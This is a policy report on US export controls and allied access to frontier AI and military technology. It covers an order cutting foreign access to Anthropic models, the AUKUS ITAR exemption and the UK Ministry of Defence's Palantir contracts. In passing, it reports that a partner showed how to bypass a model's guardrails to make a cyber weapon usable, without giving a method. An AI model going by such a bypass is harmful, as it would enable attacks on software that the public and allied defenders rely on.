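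BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A typical letter concerns a specific customer that might be helping a weapons programme, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

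The tool's speed matters to allies because the process leaves out the officials most likely to speak for them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. He testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

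Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and both fit the order awkwardly. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models served, or why a rule about those countries should shut out everybody else. Nothing in section 744.22 suggests that a hospital in Toronto or the Australian navy is such a user.

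The other provision is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but the same section sets out an interagency process with public notice. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability.

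### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The EAR also cover some transfers that never cross a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If an American chip designer shows a controlled blueprint to a Japanese colleague in Texas, the law treats the blueprint as having gone to Japan. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. The deemed export rule is how an export order could take a model away from a Canadian employee in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

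It is much less clear that using Claude involves any release. When a user in Manchester types a question, the model runs on a distant server and text comes back, but the model's weights and source code stay on the server. Whether the Commerce Department can regulate that exchange depends on what it identifies as the controlled item.

The law fits well if the controlled item is the model's weights, since a copy of the weights is the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only people who handle them, mostly Anthropic's engineers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the item could instead be Claude's answers. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Some answers could qualify, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, and answers do reach the user. On that theory the department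 could control dangerous answers, but to ban all use by foreigners it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

The broadest theory is that access alone is an export. Harvard Law Review's essay argues against it from the department's own past positions. BIS explained in 2016 that neither seeing an item briefly nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code.

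The government's best reply is that a rival can distil a model by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so access can leak some of the technology. But if slow reconstruction from object code does not count as a release, it is hard to see why slow reconstruction from answers should. Congress seems to have noticed the gap too. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would be unnecessary if the EAR already covered such use.

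Anthropic chose to negotiate, so it never put these arguments to a judge. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did so when it sued on 23 June. It argued that cloud access is not a release and alleged that its Canadian teams' loss of the models had significantly harmed its business.

The order's legal basis was weak, or at least novel, but for eighteen days that made no practical difference to anyone abroad, because a company facing criminal penalties complies before it contests an order. Allied governments had even less leverage than Anthropic, since the letter was addressed to the company and any challenge would have had to go through an American court.

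### Why everyone lost access

The order restricted access by nationality, which online services have very little information about. Anthropic could estimate a user's location from an internet address, but the order allowed an American on holiday in Rome to use Fable 5 and barred an Italian student in Boston. Telling them apart would have required passport checks or something similar for hundreds of millions of people. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

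Business customers made the problem worse because many people use Claude inside other products, such as coding tools or customer service systems, that pass requests to Anthropic automatically. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warned that a company might breach the controls if a foreign employee's work reached the model through such a tool, even if that employee had never logged in to Claude. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the uncertainty this created across the cloud industry.

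American banks, hospitals and software firms also lost access to Fable 5, and their complaints gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. This accidentally gave allies some protection, which they may not have again. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can check users' nationality next time, it can obey a similar order by cutting off foreigners alone, and the only people with a reason to complain will be unable to vote in the United States.

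### The British request and the G7

*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that Downing Street was lobbying the White House to exempt Britain from the order. The next day, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) quoted White House officials as saying there was "zero chance" of an exemption. On 17 June, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington had refused the request from Keir Starmer's government.

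These reports may share a source, since City AM and The Next Web use the same two words. Later events support them. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he cleared American organisations but no British ones, not even those in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 returned to Britain on the same day as everywhere else.

The refusal was awkward for the British government, which has built its AI policy on closeness to Washington. A British public body had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britain got no special treatment when the order came. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, published in the New Statesman, Key (2026) asked whether the country was ready to be cut out of the latest technology.

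Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from a conservative American outlet, relayed a report on 16 June that the administration would also withhold the models from the other G7 allies. These included Japan, whose security treaty with the United States did not win it an exemption, just as Britain's intelligence ties had not. The G7 leaders were meeting at Evian in France that week, with Lutnick present. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty".

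The change was most abrupt for the European Union. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away within days. Chatham House also describes attempts at the G7 to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected countries access to the most advanced models. Such a scheme would give Britain or Japan a firmer basis for access than telephoning the White House. But Washington would presumably still decide which countries to trust, and those left out would fall further behind.

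The order constrained allies' choices much more clearly than the Pentagon's designation did, because British users had the model and would have kept it without the American rule. They could only lobby, wait or use something else. Waiting was not very disruptive, since the ban lasted less than three weeks and an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's could handle most work in the meantime. Nobody has published a good measure of what allies lost, though there are individual complaints like Legion's.

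### A security measure or pressure on one company?

The administration argues that Anthropic left it no choice. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's guardrails in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. In this account, as Rozenshtein describes it, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reckless response had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk itself.

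This explanation has some merit. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a gap in them deserves attention. The government lifted the order once Anthropic had fixed the gap, as one would expect if the gap was the reason for the order. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, at the administration's request.

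The other reading is that the administration was punishing a company it already disliked. It had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier and was fighting the company in two courts. Hegseth responded to the order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

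The technical evidence that Anthropic published also makes the order look excessive. The company ran the Amazon exercise on eight weaker models, and all eight produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot, so the order kept Fable from the Royal Navy while the same capability remained available to anyone. These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an interest in playing the problem down. But it published them on the day the controls ended, along with the statement that the Commerce Department's own AI testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Misquoting the department that had just lifted the controls would have been an unwise risk.

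The comparison with OpenAI is ambiguous. OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. But Anthropic was already selling Fable and, if Sacks is right, had declined to stop. On balance, the evidence suggests that the security problem was real but small, and that officials treated it more harshly than they would have at a company they trusted. The public record isn't enough to determine how much more harshly.

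The motive for the order makes only a limited difference to allies. If it was about security, British or Japanese users can lose a model whenever an American laboratory's safeguards fail a test, and if it was about politics, whenever a laboratory falls out with the administration. They have no influence over either event, but the political one is harder to plan for, because a ministry can at least study a model's safeguards before buying it.

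### No general rule since July

The Commerce Department has not published a rule since the order on which foreigners may use a frontier model, and the current system is voluntary but backed by a threat.

The system began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order says developers may show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before release, so that officials can check it for dangerous hacking capabilities and help choose early users. It expressly creates no licensing requirement, but in July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow this process. He expected more rules on frontier releases.

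Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

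That last uncertainty had already caused trouble for Britain. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington wanted to see new American models before the British institute did. Washington had reversed that position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

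In November BIS did publish a rule on remote access, but it concerns chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop restricted countries from remotely using hardware they may not import. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed states. The rule therefore affects allies that host data centres. A Japanese data centre full of American chips may have to turn away a large Chinese customer or get American permission to serve it, but the rule does not limit a Japanese company's use of Claude.

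The same rule removed the export category for model weights, which had been in the EAR, unenforced, since 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A model that a British team trains in Britain on American chips no longer risks falling under that category. But BIS now has no entry for models on its published control list, so to restrict one quickly, it would probably send another letter.

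### What a commercial ban means for armed forces

The order's licence requirement applied to foreign defence ministries as it did to any other foreign organisation, even though they buy through special contracts and run sensitive work on closed networks. The EAR treats any organisation not incorporated in the United States as foreign. The AUKUS exemption would not have helped, because it covers ITAR licences and the order came under the EAR.

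Much defence work also relies on ordinary commercial tools. Suppose the Bristol firm that writes image-recognition software for the Royal Navy uses a programming assistant set to call the newest Claude model. The order arrived at 10:21 p.m. London time on a Friday. On Monday the firm's programmers would have found that the assistant had stopped working or switched to an older model. If the Navy had accepted the firm's way of checking code based on tests with Fable 5, someone would have had to repeat those tests, and again when Fable 5 returned.

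The loss could hurt allies most in cyber defence. Military networks run largely on commercial operating systems and routers, and a model that finds hidden flaws in these lets defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. Axios reported that the June withdrawal stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Meanwhile, according to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. American and allied agencies can defend the same network, but only the American agencies could count on having the model.

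Keeping a copy of the model on the ally's own secure computers would only partly have solved the problem, because the letter covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports. Without a licence, Anthropic could not have sent the ally an improved version or helped it pass its copy to a second agency.

### Access that narrows without an order

Laboratories can also choose to withhold a model. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to sell, and that some were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

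When a laboratory keeps a model in-house, perhaps for excellent reasons, an ally has no exemption to ask for. But some governments can still have more access to the model than others. Anthropic promised in June to give American evaluators early access to its most capable models before broad release. If a model is never broadly released, officials in Washington may have tested it when officials in Canberra or Tokyo have not.

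Allies can also learn late what the models discover. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate danger to the public, and the Financial Times reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

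Keeping the details secret was sensible, since publishing them would have given attackers a method, but it also meant that allies depended on Washington to learn what was wrong. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency received an American briefing and could then confirm that the discovery was genuine and affected algorithms in current use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to move faster to "post-quantum" standards, newer encryption that the findings do not affect.

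That job is harder for a defence ministry, because engineers may take years to replace the encryption in radios, satellites and missiles. The ministry has to know which algorithms are weak to decide what to replace first. Britain got a briefing, but an ally with looser intelligence ties to Washington might have to start without a list of weak algorithms, or wait for one.

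## The AUKUS exemption from US arms export rules

The AUKUS exemption is a large concession on military goods and know-how, though it did not help Britain and Australia when the June order came. Approved British and Australian organisations can now receive most of what the ITAR control without a licence, but they still need American permission to sell the resulting products outside the three countries.

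### AUKUS and its second pillar

Australia, the UK and the US announced AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar I is a programme to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is joint work on other military technology. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* lists autonomy and artificial intelligence among Pillar II's fields, along with undersea warfare, cyber and hypersonic weapons.

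Critics complain that Pillar II has delivered little. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, who leads Pillar II for Australia, told companies in June that much of the work is classified. His unclassified examples included several uses of AI. During the exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners ran AI algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The algorithms sorted data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating microphones that listen for submarines. The department says they found and identified submarines faster than human operators could alone. The partners have also put jointly developed models on robotic vehicles to show how the vehicles could disrupt an amphibious landing.

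Engineers can hardly build such an algorithm together without moving controlled material between countries. An American team may need to send the specifications of a sensor, explain how it behaves in cold water, and help install the finished software on an Australian aircraft. The ITAR control both the specifications, as technical data, and the help, as a "defence service".

### Who may use section 126.7

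The AUKUS exemption is section 126.7 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress created it in its defence legislation for fiscal year 2024 and made it conditional on certification of Australia's and the United Kingdom's export controls. The US State Department (2024) issued an interim rule in August 2024, which took effect on 1 September, and published the final version on 30 December 2025.

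A transfer needs no licence if it meets several conditions. It must stay within the physical territory of the three countries, and the sender, the recipient and any broker must each be eligible. The item must not appear on the Excluded Technology List, which covers items the US still reviews case by case. The value must fall below the level at which the State Department has to notify Congress, which firms work out for each shipment. The deal must not involve making "significant military equipment" abroad. The sender must also include the standard notice that the goods are subject to US export controls.

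American companies are eligible if they have registered with the State Department and nothing bars them from receiving licences. National government departments in all three countries qualify automatically. Everyone else in Britain and Australia, including universities and state governments, must become an Authorised User. An applicant signs terms and conditions, then the governments vet it and the State Department adds it to an online list.

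A single party that has not enrolled disqualifies the whole transaction from the exemption. For example, if two Authorised Users bring in a small software company that has not enrolled, the parties need a licence or another exemption.

By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorised Users, according to the State Department. Six months later, Nockels put the Australian number at about 620, so most Authorised Users are Australian unless the British total rose sharply in between. One company told the State Department that British firms were unclear about how to enrol, and that waiting for guidance from the Ministry of Defence had caused delays. The ministry has since provided more guidance.

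The exemption covers hardware, technical data, services and brokering, and it can cover classified material. Companies asked the State Department to extend it to support for troops overseas, but the department said the statute did not allow this. Instead, it wrote a narrower companion exemption, which since December 2025 has covered some support by contractors who work alongside the three countries' armed forces abroad. A British contractor could, for example, take American-licensed equipment to a Royal Navy ship docked in Japan and service it there, but could not leave it with the Japanese navy.

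Many companies seem to have kept applying for licences they did not need. In February 2026 Australian and American officials exchanged letters encouraging firms to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", in the words of the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), a fact sheet it wrote with the Pentagon. (GWEO is Australia's programme for making guided weapons.) The letters did not change the law. The companies' caution is understandable, because a licence is written approval from the regulator, whereas a firm using an exemption must judge for itself whether it qualifies and is liable if it is wrong.

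The exemption does not cover Foreign Military Sales, the government-to-government route. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in January 2026 that the department was not changing that process for Australia or the United Kingdom.

### What the Excluded Technology List keeps back

The list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, has fewer than thirty entries. They refer to the categories of the US Munitions List, the ITAR's catalogue of military items. Several unsurprising entries cover cluster munitions, parts of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and the F-22 fighter, which the US has never exported.

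The terms "artificial intelligence", "autonomy" and "source code" do not appear on the list of technologies excluded from the exemption, and "software" appears only in the last entry. The list still restricts AI, because the ITAR treat software directly related to a military item as technical data, and most entries exclude an item's "directly related technical data" along with the item. An entry that excludes a sonar and its technical data, for example, also excludes the program that recognises submarines in the sonar's signal.

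For AI, the broadest exclusion from the exemption is probably the one on missile technology. It covers most of what the US controls under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states to limit the spread of missiles and long-range drones. Software that steers a long-range drone can fall within it. But it leaves out Munitions List category VIII(h)(12), which covers flight control systems that let drones swarm, meaning that they keep formation or coordinate their targeting without a pilot for each one. So the provision closest to autonomy leaves these systems eligible for the exemption, unless another exclusion covers them.

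Other entries cover acoustic systems that detect and track vessels under water, and classified electronics for gathering intelligence. An AI that sorts intercepted radio signals could easily fall into the intelligence entry.

One company asked the State Department about a case in which Australia's defence ministry hires an American firm to advise it on a classified Australian intelligence system. No American equipment or data would leave the United States. The department replied that such a classified service is still ineligible for the exemption, because the department regulates the use of American expertise as well as American goods. It added that a service does not become classified merely because the adviser reads classified documents.

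The last entry concerns category XXI of the Munitions List, a catch-all for military items that fit nowhere else. The exemption excludes these items unless the State Department has approved them in writing. If an American laboratory developed an AI planning system unlike anything on the Munitions List, and the State Department decided to control it as a military item, the system would probably fall under category XXI. Britain and Australia would then need a licence until the department decided otherwise.

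Another entry covers anti-tamper features, which stop a user from opening or altering a system. Australia can receive a drone with the protection built in, but an Australian firm needs a licence to obtain the protective technology itself.

These entries leave a good deal of military AI eligible. An unclassified program that picks out vehicles in pictures from a short-range drone, or helps a headquarters plan fuel deliveries, would usually qualify unless it was bundled with something on the list.

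The State Department compared three months of licence requests for Australia and the United Kingdom with the list of excluded technologies, and found that about 18 per cent were for items the exemption could not cover. It processed those in 16.6 days on average, against statutory limits of 30 days for work under government agreements and 45 days for other applications. The department counted requests rather than value, so a minor part counts as much as a submarine's sonar. Companies already using the exemption were not filing requests, so the excluded share of all trade would be smaller than 18 per cent. But the most advanced Pillar II projects are more likely than routine trade to involve classified or long-range systems, so the overall figure may understate how often the exclusions affect them.

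The list does not seem to have changed in 2026, although all three governments want it shorter. The final rule of December 2025 left it as it was, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. In the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* of 30 May 2026, the three ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow it. Two days later, Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) noted that no amendment had appeared. Nockels told companies that month that the list "remains a barrier". Australian officials have been lobbying Congress to loosen the treatment of missile technology through the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*, on the rule-tracking site PolicyRisk, also points to a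 State Department review of the Munitions List and licence exemptions, which was open to public comment until 30 November 2026. Either the bill or the review could lead to a rewritten list, but neither had done so by the time the comment period closed.

### Re-export approval after the exemption

The re-export rule for products made from American technical data normally comes with a formal agreement between the firms. One company asked whether a product made with American help under the section 126.7 exemption, without such an agreement, would be free of American control.

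The Department of State says that anything a firm makes from technical data or services received under the exemption stays subject to American re-export rules. A firm accepts this in the terms and conditions when it becomes an Authorised User, and that commitment replaces the clause that an agreement would have contained. The firm can pass the product to another Authorised User in the three countries under the same exemption, but it needs an American licence or another exemption to send it anywhere else.

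Another company asked for an open general licence, a standing permission that anyone meeting its terms can use without applying, to cover exports beyond AUKUS. The licence would have let unclassified items made for AUKUS move on to NATO countries and to members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The country where an item was located, rather than the United States, would have authorised the transfer. The State Department declined because Congress had meant the new procedures to help trade among the three AUKUS partners, not onward sales.

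The faster licensing timetable for Britain, Australia and Canada applies only to exports from the United States. Companies asked for it to cover requests to re-export as well, but the State Department declined. An Australian firm can therefore expect a quick answer when it wants to receive something from America, but not when it wants to sell the resulting product to Japan, which is outside the exemption.

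Some of this may soon change. *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (IANS, 2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 the State Department announced plans for an ITAR general licence that would "pre-approve transfers of certain defence articles" to trusted partner governments. The department did not name the governments or the equipment. Fleet White, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms transfers, told a conference on 3 December that he hoped to move ahead "in the next month or so". *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reported that he said the mechanism could allow licence-free transfers of some lower-risk items to close partners, including South Korea, and compared it to an early stage of the AUKUS exemption.

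The licence White described would have the United States pre-approve transfers to partners, whereas the proposal the department rejected a year earlier would have let Britain or Australia approve onward sales themselves. It isn't yet clear whether White's licence would cover transfers from Australia.

### From Adelaide to Bristol to Tokyo

Suppose an Australian firm wants to build software that recognises small boats in thermal images. Its own images are not good enough to train the software to spot a wooden boat against warm water. An American camera maker offers it technical data on how a military camera turns heat into pixels, which would make that training possible.

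The data must first go from the United States to Adelaide. The camera maker checks that its registration is in order, that the Adelaide firm is on the Authorised User list and that nothing in the data is on the Excluded Technology List. If so, and if the value is low enough, it can send the data with the standard notice and no licence. If the camera belonged to a long-range missile, the data would probably fall under the missile technology entry. The camera maker would then apply for a licence and might wait two or three weeks, based on the department's average.

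The Adelaide firm then writes its program entirely in Australia, with Australian money. Because the firm made the program from American technical data and is bound by the terms it signed, the product is subject to American re-export rules.

If an Adelaide firm that is an Authorised User wants to share a US-controlled program with a Bristol firm that writes image-recognition software for the Royal Navy, section 126.7 covers the transfer without an American licence, provided the Bristol firm is also an Authorised User. The Adelaide firm must also follow Australian law, which has its own exemption for exports to the UK and the US and asks the exporter to give notice. The Bristol firm can pass the program to the Royal Navy, since the Ministry of Defence is an eligible government department. But it can't use the exemption to send the program to its own engineers in a Paris office, which is outside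 Australia, the UK and the US.

The Adelaide firm finds a buyer in Japan. Section 126.7 doesn't apply, so the firm asks the State Department for approval, naming the Japanese user and explaining what the program is for. No special deadline applies to the request. The firm must also satisfy Australia's export controls.

One possible shortcut is the older exemption for American components in equipment sold to friendly governments, including Japan's. The State Department confirmed in December 2025 that it remains available for items that left the US under section 126.7. If the Adelaide firm were selling the Japanese government a drone with the American camera inside, it might only need to notify the department afterwards. But the exemption is for components, and technical data that shaped a piece of software is not obviously a component, so a careful firm would apply for approval or at least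 ask the department first.

If the department refuses, the Adelaide firm has a harder problem than the Japanese drone maker, which could fit another camera. Nobody can easily remove what a trained model has learned from a particular set of data, because training spreads it across millions of numbers. To offer Japan a version free of American control, the firm would probably have to train and test a new model without the American data, and keep records to prove that it had used nothing from the first project in the second.

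The Adelaide firm would do better to decide before the first transfer whether it expects to sell to Japan. If it does, it could ask the camera maker to seek approval that covers the Japanese sale, because an exporter may apply for a licence even when the exemption is available. This would take longer, but the firm would know whether the sale was approved before it spent money on the product.

### The undersea drone project

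In Singapore on 30 May 2026, the three defence ministers announced the first "signature project" under Pillar II. The partners will develop payloads and enabling systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery starting in 2027. Payloads are the equipment a vehicle carries, such as sensors or weapons, and enabling systems let vehicles share information and work with others. Britain has promised £150 million. John Healey, the British defence secretary, admitted that until then "we talked too much and delivered too little", according to Squire Patton Boggs.

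Each country will first develop its own payloads, concentrating on a different kind of effect. All three navies should be able to buy and fit one another's payloads. Joint development will follow in a later phase. Nockels said Australia will start with payloads it was already considering for its own forces, to meet the 2027 date.

Officials have published very little about AI in this project. The joint statement does not mention it, and the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) promises "shared standards" and "common control systems" but mentions neither AI nor autonomy. The vehicles will almost certainly need some AI, since radio barely works under water and a vehicle out of contact has to steer and sort its sonar readings by itself. Three Australian companies won contracts worth over $6 million in an AUKUS competition on undersea communications and the control of autonomous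 systems, and Nockels said their work would support the signature project.

The common control systems may matter more for Australia's choices than any payload. If all three navies steer their vehicles through the same software, Australian payloads must work with it, and so must any Australian model that classifies sonar contacts. Neither document covers who will write that software or who may change it. *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the algorithms in such systems detect some patterns more readily than others, and that access rules determine who watches a live feed and who hears about it later.

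The Excluded Technology List may also limit use of the exemption. Squire Patton Boggs warns that the most sensitive work might need ordinary licences because the list still includes classified payloads for undersea vehicles and techniques for making them harder to detect. The entry itself is somewhat narrower, covering design methods, engineering analysis and manufacturing know-how for items used only in classified payloads or in classified techniques for hiding the vehicles. The Australian navy could probably receive a finished American payload under the exemption if no other entry applied, but Australian engineers could not freely learn how to design one, which they would presumably need to do in the joint phase. One company told the State Department that the entry would disrupt both pillars, but the department kept it to protect critical technologies.

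### How far the exemption frees allies

The exemption saves time, and companies use it. Nockels reported nearly 2,500 notices of intended transfers to the UK and the US in just under two years, and more than $460 million (presumably Australian dollars) in licence-free exports from Australia. These figures cover exports under Australia's own matching exemption, so they show that Australian firms have found customers in the other two countries but don't measure how much American technology entered Australia under section 126.7.

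For eligible items, an Authorised User can now share technical documents with another Authorised User without asking the State Department. Besides saving paperwork, this means an Australian firm could, in principle, avoid waiting for US approval to retrain a recognition model that performs badly in tropical water. The American supplier must still be willing to hand over the data, because the exemption permits transfers but does not require them.

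The exemption makes American technology easier to use, so more Australian and British products will contain it and carry the re-export condition. The February 2026 letters encourage firms to use the exemption whenever they can, which saves time but also means that more firms sign the American terms. Both governments also had to adjust their own laws. Australia passed a defence trade act in 2024, with new offences that took effect in March 2025, and Britain issued a matching licence.

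The re-export condition is not a strong objection to the exemption, because the exemption did not create it. An Australian firm that built software from American data in 2020 would usually have needed the same approval to sell it to Japan, under its agreement with the American supplier. For a given product, the exemption removes one licence and leaves the re-export requirement largely unchanged. It does change the number of firms subject to that requirement, but those firms choose to accept it. A company that doesn't want the condition can decline American data and remain free to sell its product, subject to Australian law.

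Australian firms have less reason to choose non-American data as American data becomes easier to obtain. Suppose a French company offers an Adelaide firm camera data similar to an American supplier's. Before 2024, the firm had to wait for a licence to get the American data, which gave it a reason to consider the French data. Now the American data can arrive the same week, so the firm would need another reason to choose the French data, such as a likely Japanese customer. France also controls arms exports, so its data might come with conditions too.

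Neither Australia nor the UK can do much about the rules alone. The State Department runs the Authorised User list. It also writes the Excluded Technology List, which it has promised to review every year for the first five years. It consults both allies, and they have won changes, including the exemption for supporting forces overseas. But Australian officials have to ask Congress if they want the missile technology entry rewritten.

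The exemption also doesn't address the contract terms that American prime contractors pass down to their suppliers. Nockels named cybersecurity accreditation as one of the more pressing barriers companies still report, and the partners were looking for practical fixes by the end of 2026. An Authorised User in Britain can receive an American missile maker's data without a licence, but may still have to move to an American-approved cloud before storing it.

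## The UK Ministry of Defence and Palantir

The British Ministry of Defence has worked with Palantir since at least 2015, according to Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*. In December 2025 it signed a three-year contract with the company worth £240.6 million without inviting other bids, arguing that changing supplier would be too difficult. No American law or contract clause obliged the ministry to buy from Palantir, and British officials made nearly every decision. The case is therefore a good test of the view that allies freely choose their ties to American suppliers.

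### What the software does

Suppose a naval planner wants to know which frigates could sail within a week. One database lists the crews' leave, another lists fuel stocks, and a contractor's spreadsheet lists spare parts. Each may use a different name for the same ship. Palantir's software cleans these records and links them in what the company calls an "ontology", a shared map of objects and their relationships. Each frigate becomes a single object with its crew, fuel and parts attached, and the planner can ask what would happen if a pump failed or half the crew moved to another ship.

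The ministry uses the software for much more than logistics. *UK5* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), the public notice announcing the contract, states that the software supports "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making" at different levels of secrecy. Individual teams decide whether to use it. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, said in a written answer that the ministry does not routinely publish a list of the projects that do (Ministry of Defence, 2026). Colbert's outlet, the Nerve, has reported that Palantir's government work extends to nuclear defence systems.

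Ball notes in *Can MAGA tech firm Palantir be trusted to run Britain's data* that Palantir, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, does not make its own AI models. It connects other companies' models to its customers' data, which is how Claude could have reached the ministry. The ministry therefore depends separately on Palantir's platform and on the models running on it, even if it pays for both through one supplier.

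### From £75 million to £240 million

The first ministry-wide agreement ran from December 2022 to November 2025 and cost about £75 million. It covered the ministry's demand for Palantir's tools "at all security classifications", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023).

The ministry did not advertise that contract either. In Empty City's *Land and Expand*, David Allen Green, a former government procurement lawyer, examines the public documents. He explains that the rules that apparently applied in 2022 allowed the ministry to skip a competition only if no reasonable alternative existed and it had not artificially narrowed its requirement. He also notes that Palantir's press release described a plan running to 2030, although the contract ended in 2025.

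On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Defence Secretary John Healey signed a wider partnership with Palantir. The company promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, create up to 350 jobs and make London its European defence headquarters. It also agreed to mentor small British defence firms and help them sell in the United States. The government said it and Palantir would develop AI for military planning and targeting that the company had already tested in Ukraine. According to the UK Defence Journal, they would also explore further opportunities over five years.

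The ministry announced the new contract on 17 December and then had to wait eight working days before signing, so that other firms could object. This period fell over Christmas, and the ministry signed on 30 December, the day the wait ended. The contract took effect on 1 April 2026 and runs to 31 March 2029.

The new contract is worth more than three times the 2022 agreement, and the official notices contain no explanation for the increase. This comparison probably exaggerates the rise in spending. Colbert found that the ministry spent £196 million on Palantir between April 2021 and 2026, or roughly £39 million a year. Annual spending would roughly double under the new contract, to about £80 million. Wider use could explain that rise, but so could higher prices from a supplier that knew it had no rival.

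The same figures show that the ministry spent far more than £75 million in those years, so the published agreement revealed little about the relationship. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) cites a Financial Times finding that £186 million of the ministry's spending on Palantir over the past decade is missing from its published contracts.

### How one award justifies the next

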